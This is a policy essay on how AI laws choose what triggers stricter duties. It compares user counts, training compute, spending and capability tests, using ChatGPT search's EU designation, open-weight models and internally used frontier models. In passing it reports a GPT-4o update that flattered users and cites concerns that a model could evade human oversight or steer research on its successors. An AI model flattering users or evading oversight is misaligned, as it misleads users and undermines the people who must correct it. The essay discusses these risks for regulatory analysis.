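Even if hosts reported the users, the AI Act's extra duties would fall on the model's developer. The developer of an open-weight model may have had no part in the decisions that made it popular. Suppose a university publishes a model and a company builds it into an app with 50 million users. The university could become responsible for testing the model and reducing its risks across that user base, even though it didn't seek those users, earns nothing from them and can't observe them.

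There are good reasons to involve the developer anyway. It knows the training data and can often correct a fault at its source, which is better than leaving hundreds of hosts to find the same fault separately. A large company like Alibaba also benefits when others adopt its models, and it can afford to test them. But what a developer can do shrinks once the weights are public:

| Duty | Developer, after release | Host |
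|---|---|---|
| Test for bias or harmful answers | Yes | Yes |
| Warn users | Only by public notice | Directly |
| Replace a faulty version | Can publish a new one, but not remove old copies | Yes, for its own users |
| Report incidents | Only those it hears about | Yes, if users complain or logs reveal them |
| Cut off someone who misuses the model | No | Yes |

OpenAI was able to withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. If a developer had released that update as open weights, the developer could only have published a better version and asked people to switch. Hosts with millions of users might have switched within days, but copies on laptops and in unmaintained products would have stayed the same.

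A sensible division would give hosts and app makers the duties that depend on contact with users, such as handling incidents and installing corrected versions. Those with more users would have heavier duties. The developer would test the model, publish the results and tell known hosts about serious faults. Hugging Face could put a warning on a faulty model's page and on the pages of its known derivatives.

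An open-weight developer's most useful safety work has to happen before publication, when the model has no users to count. A law could instead base its requirements on the reach of the developer's earlier models. For example, if hosts reported 20 million users for one version of Qwen, Alibaba would have to test the next version more thoroughly before publishing it. This rule would still not cover a new developer's first widely used model.

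A developer can also run a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights, which lets the developer count users and fix problems while it still controls every copy. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, offering it only on its own platform from 16 July 2026 until it published the weights 11 days later.

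## Delay and internal deployment

Duties triggered by user numbers can take effect late, even for a service that its developer hosts and can correct at any time. ChatGPT search probably passed 45 million monthly users in the EU in January 2025, but the DSA's strictest duties will apply to it only from January 2027.

### From 11 million to 186 million users

OpenAI has declared five averages for ChatGPT search in the EU:

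| Counting period | Average monthly users in the EU | Published |
|---|---|---|
| To 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | By January 2025 |
| Six months to 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | April 2025 |
| Six months to 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | October 2025 |
| Six months to 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | April 2026 |
| Six months to 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | By December 2026 |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI launched the search feature only at the end of October 2024, so the 11.2 million were probably users of earlier web-browsing tools. The 120.4 million figure was online by 21 October 2025, the date of a social media post that Travel Tomorrow reproduces. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* dates it to 22 October.

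OpenAI hasn't published figures for single months, but the averages allow a rough estimate of when the service passed 45 million. The midpoints of the second and third periods are six months apart, and the average rose by 79.1 million between them:

**(120.4 million − 41.3 million) ÷ 6 ≈ 13.2 million more users each month**

At that rate, ChatGPT search had about 35 million users in December 2024 and 48 million in January 2025. If the number of users instead grew by a steady percentage, it passed 45 million in February. Either way, between 60 and 75 million people used ChatGPT search in March 2025, the last month of a period for which OpenAI declared an average of 41.3 million. OpenAI did nothing wrong by declaring the lower figure, because the law requires an average.

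### Where the 23 months went

From the end of January 2025 to the start of January 2027 is 23 months, which divide as follows:

| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| The six-month average passes 45 million | End of January to end of April 2025 (estimate) | 3 |
| OpenAI publishes an average above 45 million | To October 2025 | 6 |
| The Commission designates ChatGPT | To 31 August 2026 | 10 |
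| The duties start to apply | To January 2027 | 4 |

The six-month delay before publication was partly bad luck. OpenAI's average user count for the period to March 2025 was 8% below the 45 million threshold. If it had been 3.7 million higher, OpenAI would have declared a figure above the threshold that April, and the Commission could have started work six months earlier.

Classifying ChatGPT was the longest step. A Commission spokesperson said on 22 October 2025 that an assessment had begun, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission spent the next ten months deciding whether a chatbot that searches the web is legally a search engine, even though the user number was never in doubt. On 2 February 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March, as Agence Europe reported. A Commission source already likened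 ChatGPT to a search engine, and the Commission eventually reached the same conclusion, five months after its target.

The Commission has been faster with services that fit a category. Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, opened in the EU in April 2023, and its rival Shein opened its EU site to outside sellers that June. Shein reported 108 million users in February 2024. According to the European Commission's list of designated services, the Commission designated Shein in April 2024, 10 months after its marketplace opened, and Temu on 31 May, 13 months after it opened. The Commission designated ChatGPT search 22 months after its launch.

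In November 2025, the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) cited Temu and Shein as evidence that the designation process is fast and effective, and concluded that the threshold of 45 million users was adequate. It added that generative AI might require the Commission to revisit its view of the law's categories in the evaluation due by November 2027. Temu and Shein do show that the Commission can count users quickly, but both are plainly marketplaces and so were easy to classify. The next new kind of AI product could be delayed by classification, as ChatGPT was.

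Only the DSA's stricter duties came late for OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI and the Commission had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines since 2024. OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the day the stricter duties start, according to the text of the law in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*.

Enforcement can add years. The Commission opened proceedings against Temu five months after designating it and issued preliminary findings nine months later. In May 2026, two years after the designation, it fined the company €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. As Rijo points out, the DSA has no deadline for finishing a case. If a case against OpenAI moved at the same pace, a first fine would come in the second half of 2028.

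### How far an average falls behind

A six-month average counts the latest month equally with the five before it, so it understates the current audience of any growing service. If the number of users is multiplied by g each month, then:

**users in the latest month = six-month average × 6 ÷ (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + 1/g³ + 1/g⁴ + 1/g⁵)**

With growth of 20% a month, g is 1.2 and the sum in brackets is about 3.99. The latest month is therefore about 1.5 times the average. The next table applies the formula at the moment when the average reaches 45 million:

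| Growth per month | Users in the latest month | Users above 45 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 million | 11 million |
| 20% | 68 million | 23 million |
| 50% | 99 million | 54 million |
| 100% | 137 million | 92 million |

The average takes roughly two months to catch up in every row, but a faster-growing service gains far more users in that time. ChatGPT search grew by about 20% a month between the second and third periods.

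Few services keep doubling every month, but AI products can gain users very quickly at first, especially when their makers already have an audience. Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT had over 100 million users worldwide within months of its release in November 2022. In October 2026, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's AI agent, in a month and a half. If a service gained users in the EU at that pace, it would reach 45 million in less than seven months. On ChatGPT's timetable, the strictest duties would then apply to it two and a half years after launch.

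Account numbers overstate active use. But an agent that can send email and spend money can do more damage per user than a search tool, so the same duties might be justified for an agent with fewer users.

### When late duties are good enough

Duties that arrive two years late can still cover most of the exposure to some harms. Suppose each month of use carries the same small risk, as it might with a slight political slant or a gradual increase in emotional dependence. Total harm then depends on user-months, each being one person's use of the service for one month. If ChatGPT search keeps its latest average until the end of 2026, it will have accumulated about 3.5 billion user-months in the EU during the 23 months of delay. If it stayed at that level for the rest of a ten-year period, the total would be about 21.5 billion, so the duties would arrive after 16% of the use and cover the rest.

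As with China's user threshold for companion apps, waiting lets OpenAI's assessment draw on evidence from real use. It also spares services that never become large. Fixing a political slant in 2027 still helps everyone who uses the service afterwards, and some of the effect on earlier users will have faded by then. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, more than half of the change in opinion was gone after a month.

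This argument depends on the harm being gradual and the service lasting. If ChatGPT search had lost its users after two years, the duties would have covered none of its use. The argument also fails for harms tied to a date. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands all held national elections in 2025, and a risk assessment in 2027 can't protect those votes. It fails too for irreversible harms, such as suicide, and for harms that are over within days. In April 2025, OpenAI released and withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. ChatGPT search had probably passed the threshold by then, but its strictest duties were still 20 months away.

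The ten months of classification make up less than half of the 23 months but account for about half of the user-months, because ChatGPT search had many more users by then. Shortening that stage would therefore do more good than removing the same number of months from the beginning.

### Ways to act sooner

The simplest change would be to count single months and publish the figures monthly. OpenAI might then have declared 48 million users in February 2025, about eight months before it declared 120.4 million in October. Single-month figures are more volatile, though. A feature that goes viral in December could bring in millions of people who leave by February, and the company would have to prepare an audit for users it no longer had. Requiring two or three consecutive months above the threshold would prevent most of these cases but add back some of the delay.

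The Commission can already do part of this without a new law. Under Article 33(4), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, it doesn't have to rely on a company's published figures, as long as it gives the company 10 working days to respond. In spring 2025, OpenAI's declared average had almost quadrupled in five months to 41.3 million users, so the Commission had a good reason to ask for its latest monthly numbers.

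Forecasts could let the work start even earlier. A law could require a company to give notice when it expects to pass a user threshold within six months, much as the AI Act requires early notice for compute. Companies are bad at predicting whether a new product will succeed, and a company that wants to delay regulation could predict slow growth. A forecast also can't justify designation under the DSA, which requires a service to already have 45 million users. But the Commission could use one to start its legal analysis, and if a chatbot it examined never reached the threshold, it would have wasted only some of its lawyers' time.

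The Commission wouldn't need forecasts if it began classifying unfamiliar services at half the threshold, or 22.5 million users. ChatGPT search passed that level in the average published in April 2025. With the same ten months of analysis, the Commission would have finished in February 2026 instead of August. This looks like the best remedy for delay under the DSA, because it targets the longest stage and puts no new duties on small companies.

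Regulators could use a trigger based on growth to identify the next large service while it is still small. The trigger needs a minimum size, because an app that grows from 100 users to 400 has quadrupled but is still too small to matter. A rule covering services that have at least 10 million users and have tripled their user numbers within six months would have included ChatGPT search by April 2025. It would also include a photo filter that is popular for only two weeks, and it would miss a service that grows by 5% a month for years. Rapid growth is therefore a good reason to ask a company for information, but not to impose an audit.

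Provisional duties could protect users while a service's legal category is in dispute. A company that declares more than 45 million users could be required to assess its risks and preserve data for researchers, even if the regulator hasn't yet decided which category the service belongs to. If the company wins the dispute, these duties would end. It would have paid for an assessment the law didn't require, but the cost is modest for a company of that size, and it should probably know its risks anyway. The four-month grace period could also start from that declaration. OpenAI learned in October 2025 that designation was possible, so by August 2026 it had had ten months to prepare.

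Imposing duties from the first day, as China does, avoids the delay but burdens every small provider. A narrower rule could cover only companies that already have a large audience. When a company with 100 million users in the EU adds an AI feature, it can reach most of them within weeks, so regulators don't need to wait six months to find out whether the feature will be widely available. The DSA already works this way for new functions inside designated services. Extending it to any large company's new product would have covered ChatGPT search if ChatGPT as a whole had enough EU users when the feature launched. OpenAI's figures cover only search, so they don't show whether it did.

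### Powerful models with no outside users

None of these remedies helps with a model that its developer uses only internally. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that each company's tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep online communication secure. The problem lies in the mathematics itself, so correcting a programming error won't fix it. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Even so, both have moved up the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

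The models had no outside users, so multiplying users by harm per use gives an expected harm of zero. But a thief or a malicious employee might have been able to use one of the models to attack systems that billions of people rely on. The companies took this risk seriously enough to restrict access to the findings, tighten security around their most capable models and strengthen safeguards on both internal and commercial models.

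The two developers say they also told the American government promptly, but they are withholding the exact timeline of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check this. They did not say that any law required them to report. They handled a dangerous finding responsibly in this case, but a regulator can't assume that every developer would.

Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research had already argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, where almost no rules apply. They worry in particular about two risks that user numbers wouldn't reveal. A model with the wrong goals could influence the research that produces its successors, and a company could gain a great deal of power from its models without anyone outside noticing.

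### What the law says about internal use

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer's published safety framework must cover catastrophic risks from its internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. New York's RAISE Act will require similar reports from January 2027.

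Training compute triggers these duties, so they can apply before a model has any users, but they would cover the cryptography findings poorly. Researchers who discover a weakness with a model's help and keep it secret haven't caused a catastrophic incident as SB 53 defines it. A developer might mention the finding in its next summary, but the state can't approve or refuse internal use in the meantime. A laboratory with little revenue wouldn't have to send a summary.

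The EU's rules depend more on release. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 97 adds that the rules for general-purpose models shouldn't apply when a developer uses its own model only for internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected.

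The scope of this exemption is unclear. Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of the code for its public chatbot. The developer could call this an internal process, but a regulator could reply that the chatbot now depends on the model, so the model is essential to a service provided to others. A model used only to run experiments for its successor would be easier to exempt, although it may be more dangerous. If the developer later releases the model, the duty to assess risks throughout its life gives the Commission some information about the period before release, but only afterwards.

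### A waiting period before AI builds the next AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a trigger aimed at internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. The essay sets out five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

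The speed limit is a compulsory wait between finishing a much stronger model and using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. During the wait, the developer and outside evaluators could look for dangerous abilities and signs that the model evades oversight.

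This requires the check when the risk begins, and a developer can't avoid it by postponing release. It would also apply far sooner than a user threshold. Even 90 days is shorter than the four months a company gets to comply after designation under the DSA.

A law would have to define "much stronger" precisely, which would be difficult, or developers could release a series of small improvements, each below the threshold. It would also have to define helping to build the next model. An engineer who asks a new model to fix one error in the training software has used it for that purpose, but a ban on every such use would be hard to police. The limit could instead apply to large-scale use, measured by how much computing the model uses for AI research. That would be more informative than the number of employees with access, because 30 researchers can run thousands of copies of a model at once.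 Evaluators inside the company could check the records, which is one reason the five principles work better together than separately.

Some critics think the proposal is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

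The disagreement is mainly about how long it takes to learn whether a model is safe. If good tests exist and need a few weeks, a wait of 60 to 90 days is useful. If researchers don't yet know how to test for the most serious problems, the wait will end before they have an answer, and the law would need to let a regulator extend it. Without that power, evaluators could find a problem during the wait but would have no way to stop the developer from going ahead.

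## Which systems each kind of trigger catches

User counts miss a powerful model that its developer does not release, and compute thresholds also miss some systems. The table below compares six systems. A trigger "catches" a system if the system passes a threshold in at least one of the laws already described and gets extra duties as a result. Most of the compute figures are estimates that Epoch AI published in mid-2025, because developers rarely disclose their own. The last two rows describe typical products, so their user numbers are invented.

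| System | Training compute in FLOP | Users | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | About 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o (estimate); newer models probably more | 185.6 million a month in the EU for search, to September 2026 | Both |
| Frontier model used only by its developer | Undisclosed, probably above 10^26 | None outside the company | Compute only |
| Companion app such as Character.AI | Undisclosed; under 10^24 if it ran on a model like Llama 3.1-8B | Roughly 20 million a month worldwide in late 2025, according to press reports | Reach only, where the threshold is low |
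| Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model | 7.9 × 10^24 (estimate) | Unknown | Neither |
| Specialised model sold to a few hospitals | Probably far below 10^25 | 2,000 staff | Neither |
| Small app that makes sexual images of real people | Probably far below 10^25 | 50,000 | Neither |

User-number and compute triggers both catch ChatGPT, but the DSA applies to its search service whichever model writes the answer, while compute rules apply to each model separately. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is enough to meet the EU's threshold but not California's. It estimates between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI also used in ChatGPT, which is below both thresholds. ChatGPT users could therefore switch from a model that the EU's compute rule covers to one that it doesn't.

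Only a compute threshold catches unreleased frontier models, and the EU may exempt them even if they exceed the threshold. Outsiders can't check how many of these models exist. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP includes only those that developers have publicly disclosed.

Whether a law covers Character.AI can depend on where it sets its user threshold. An audience of 20 million would be 200 times China's threshold for companion apps if the app operated there, but less than half the DSA's threshold of 45 million even if every user lived in the EU.

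Qwen2.5-72B, which Alibaba released in 2024, falls about 21% short of the EU's compute threshold. It may have millions of users through other companies' products, but nobody is required to count them. Training compute is also hard to check from outside the company. Epoch AI tested a method that infers it from benchmark scores, and the method put Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly twice the true figure and above the threshold. The method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a regulator would need the developer's own records for any model near the threshold.

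The hospital model is missed because its danger comes from where people use it. Röttger and colleagues mention use in healthcare, infrastructure and finance as another possible meaning of reach, but leave it outside their study. A training compute trigger would not catch the model either. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio and game-playing and found none.

It found no image generators above that level either. The well-known Stable Diffusion 3 took less than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds but concedes that they are "poorly suited" to dealing with sexual images made without consent. A user threshold would work no better against an app with 50,000 users, each of whom may have several victims.

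### Whether the duties address the harm

A law can catch a system and still do little about the harm it causes, and ChatGPT is the clearest example. The duties triggered by the compute threshold mostly concern frontier dangers such as cyberattacks. The DSA's duties cover mental well-being, but perhaps only when ChatGPT searches the web. If someone discusses suicide with ChatGPT, neither set of strict rules would clearly require OpenAI to assess that conversation.

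If the image app grew to 2 million users a month and became available in California, the state's AI Transparency Act would require it to put a hidden marker in every picture. The marker might help a victim prove that a picture is fake, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making or sharing the picture.

Lowering a threshold to catch more systems can have the same problem. If legislators cut the compute threshold until it covered the hospital model, its supplier might have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but patients need to know how often it misses sepsis. Medical device rules are a better way to require the supplier to measure that.

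*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold that fits the law's aim. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt companies by headcount or revenue. One meant to prevent misuse could rely on tests of what a model can do, and one meant to address disruption across society could use measures of the model's impact. The report adds that a developer can't easily follow rules about training data if it learns only after release that they apply, so a user threshold is a bad trigger for such rules.

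### Small services that do a lot of harm

Amazon and Zalando both argued before the General Court that audience size is a poor guide to risk, and they had a point. The DSA's strictest class includes Wikipedia, which few people would consider as risky as TikTok, and leaves out many small sites that are much riskier than either.

Britain has had a similar argument. In 2023 Parliament changed the Online Safety Bill so that the government could put small but risky sites in the law's strictest class. But the government's 2025 regulations require more than 7 million British users for that class, which excludes the suicide forums that campaigners wanted to include. The law's basic duties on illegal content still apply to sites of any size, and in April 2025 the regulator, Ofcom, used them to open an investigation into one such forum.

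The best reply to the objection is that a threshold also determines how regulators spend their time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, expect regulators to be short of attention and technical skill even if they have plenty of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant with 100 million users seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each year, or 1,000 people. Suppose also that 1,000 small companion apps with 20,000 users each harm one user in 1,000, or 20 people per app. If an audit halves the harm, auditing the assistant spares 500 people. Auditing ten of the small apps spares 100, although each app is 100 times as dangerous per user.

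But the small apps together harm 20,000 people, 20 times as many as the assistant. The regulator can't audit them all, but a simple rule for every app, such as referring suicidal users to a crisis line, would spare 2,000 people if it reduced the harm by only a tenth. So the example supports a user threshold for audits and other duties that take up a regulator's time, but not for simple precautions, which should apply to every app. California's companion chatbot law already works this way.

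Neither audits nor precautions suit the image app, which a ban like the EU's covers at any size.

### Ways to combine triggers

A law can apply when a system passes either threshold, as South Korea's does with revenue and users. Among the six systems, this would cover ChatGPT, the unreleased frontier model and, with a low enough user threshold, the companion app. If all of them had the same duties, some duties would make no sense for some systems. The companion app's developer might have to protect an ordinary model against theft by foreign governments, and the unreleased model's developer might have to give researchers access to user data even though the model has no users.

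Requiring a system to pass both the compute and user thresholds would leave only ChatGPT. A second condition keeps the class small, which matters more each year because a fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. California added revenue as a second condition for its strictest duties. The State Assembly committee that proposed this wanted to spare start-ups and suggested a threshold of $100 million a year, but the final figure was $500 million. Making users the second condition would be a mistake for catastrophic risk, since it would exclude every unreleased model.

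The third option is to give each trigger its own duties. Developers that pass the compute threshold would have to secure the model, test it for dangerous abilities and report on internal use. Developers that pass the user threshold would have to test for bias, flattery and bad answers to people in distress, report incidents and provide data to researchers. Both sets of duties would apply to ChatGPT, only the compute duties would apply to the unreleased model, and only the user duties would apply to the companion app. This looks like the best of the three designs, although companies would have to keep track of more definitions.

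In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend lighter duties for smaller companies and several definitions of a covered model, so that each duty applies only where it is useful. They also suggest exempting a model from some duties if it has fallen out of use, or if months of deployment show that it hasn't added to a particular risk.

They prefer to combine compute with a test of capabilities, using compute as an easy first filter. A regulator could, for instance, require tests of every model above 10^26 FLOP and impose the heaviest duties only on those that do well on tasks useful to an attacker. Other proposals use capability from the start to define which models they cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts general-purpose models and systems as frontier AI if they are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks.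 The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to commission a definition based on capabilities, partly because the definitions in different laws may diverge.

A definition based on a model's abilities could catch a small model that performs unusually well. But a developer can't be sure of those abilities until after training, and people disagree about which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous ability brings extra duties, developers have a reason not to look for one.

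### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by applying the law to whole companies. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they leave open what a covered company would have to do. It might, for example, have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, including unreleased ones.

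They compare banks with drug companies. A regulator can approve a drug once because the pills don't normally become riskier after they leave the factory, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product dangerous. They think AI is more like banking, because developers keep changing their models and some risks don't come from a particular model. For example, a spy on the staff might steal a research secret, or a company might run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a compute threshold.

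Their main complaint about compute thresholds is that training compute has become a worse guide to ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering and does better when it has more time. A few months later, the smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, although its training probably used less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute is also becoming harder to define. A law would have to specify whether to count compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier point.

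According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. Over the same period, OpenAI's annual spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A compute threshold set between the two models would have missed the better one, while a $1 billion spending threshold would have covered OpenAI in both years. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, so the example shows only that compute can be a misleading measure for one generation of models.

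The spending test would cover OpenAI, and therefore ChatGPT and any frontier model that OpenAI used only internally. It would probably also cover Alibaba, and therefore Qwen2.5-72B, which both of the other triggers missed, but an American law would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company that gives its models away. The test wouldn't cover the makers of the hospital model or the image app, and it probably wouldn't cover the maker of Character.AI.

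Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two weaknesses in the proposal. First, a company could split its research among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot with so few companies at the frontier. Second, if cheap models become able to help people make biological weapons, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss many dangerous models. They admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond making critical infrastructure more resilient and perhaps writing separate rules for companies behind the frontier.

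*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called generic company-based thresholds, such as headcount, "generally undesirable". A threshold based on AI spending partly avoids this objection because it excludes large companies that are only experimenting with AI. However, it would miss a small company that builds an influential model for much less than $1 billion.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer to combine compute with other measures. They accept that giving a model more time to answer improves its results, but if two models get the same time, the one with more training compute still tends to do better. They also think most developers can easily tell whether they are above a compute threshold, because models differ so much in size.

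The venture capital firm a16z objects to thresholds based on the cost of training a model and argues for revenue thresholds instead. It says small teams now build expensive models, so training cost doesn't separate small developers from large ones. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an obvious interest in which threshold is used. Its argument is also weaker against a threshold of $1 billion in annual spending, because a start-up that spends that much can afford a safety team, however few people it employs.

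Legislators can combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a law could use a model's training compute to decide which companies it covers and then regulate how those companies behave. They call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the problems of counting compute. California's SB 53, signed less than three months after their paper appeared, is close to that design.

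A newer version would have the industry regulate itself under government supervision, much as American stockbrokers do. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body of this kind for AI. Its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and developers could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the largest companies would control the body or that its rules would be stifling. It would also need a test for who counts as a frontier developer. If that test considered only released models, a company could avoid the rules by not releasing its best model.
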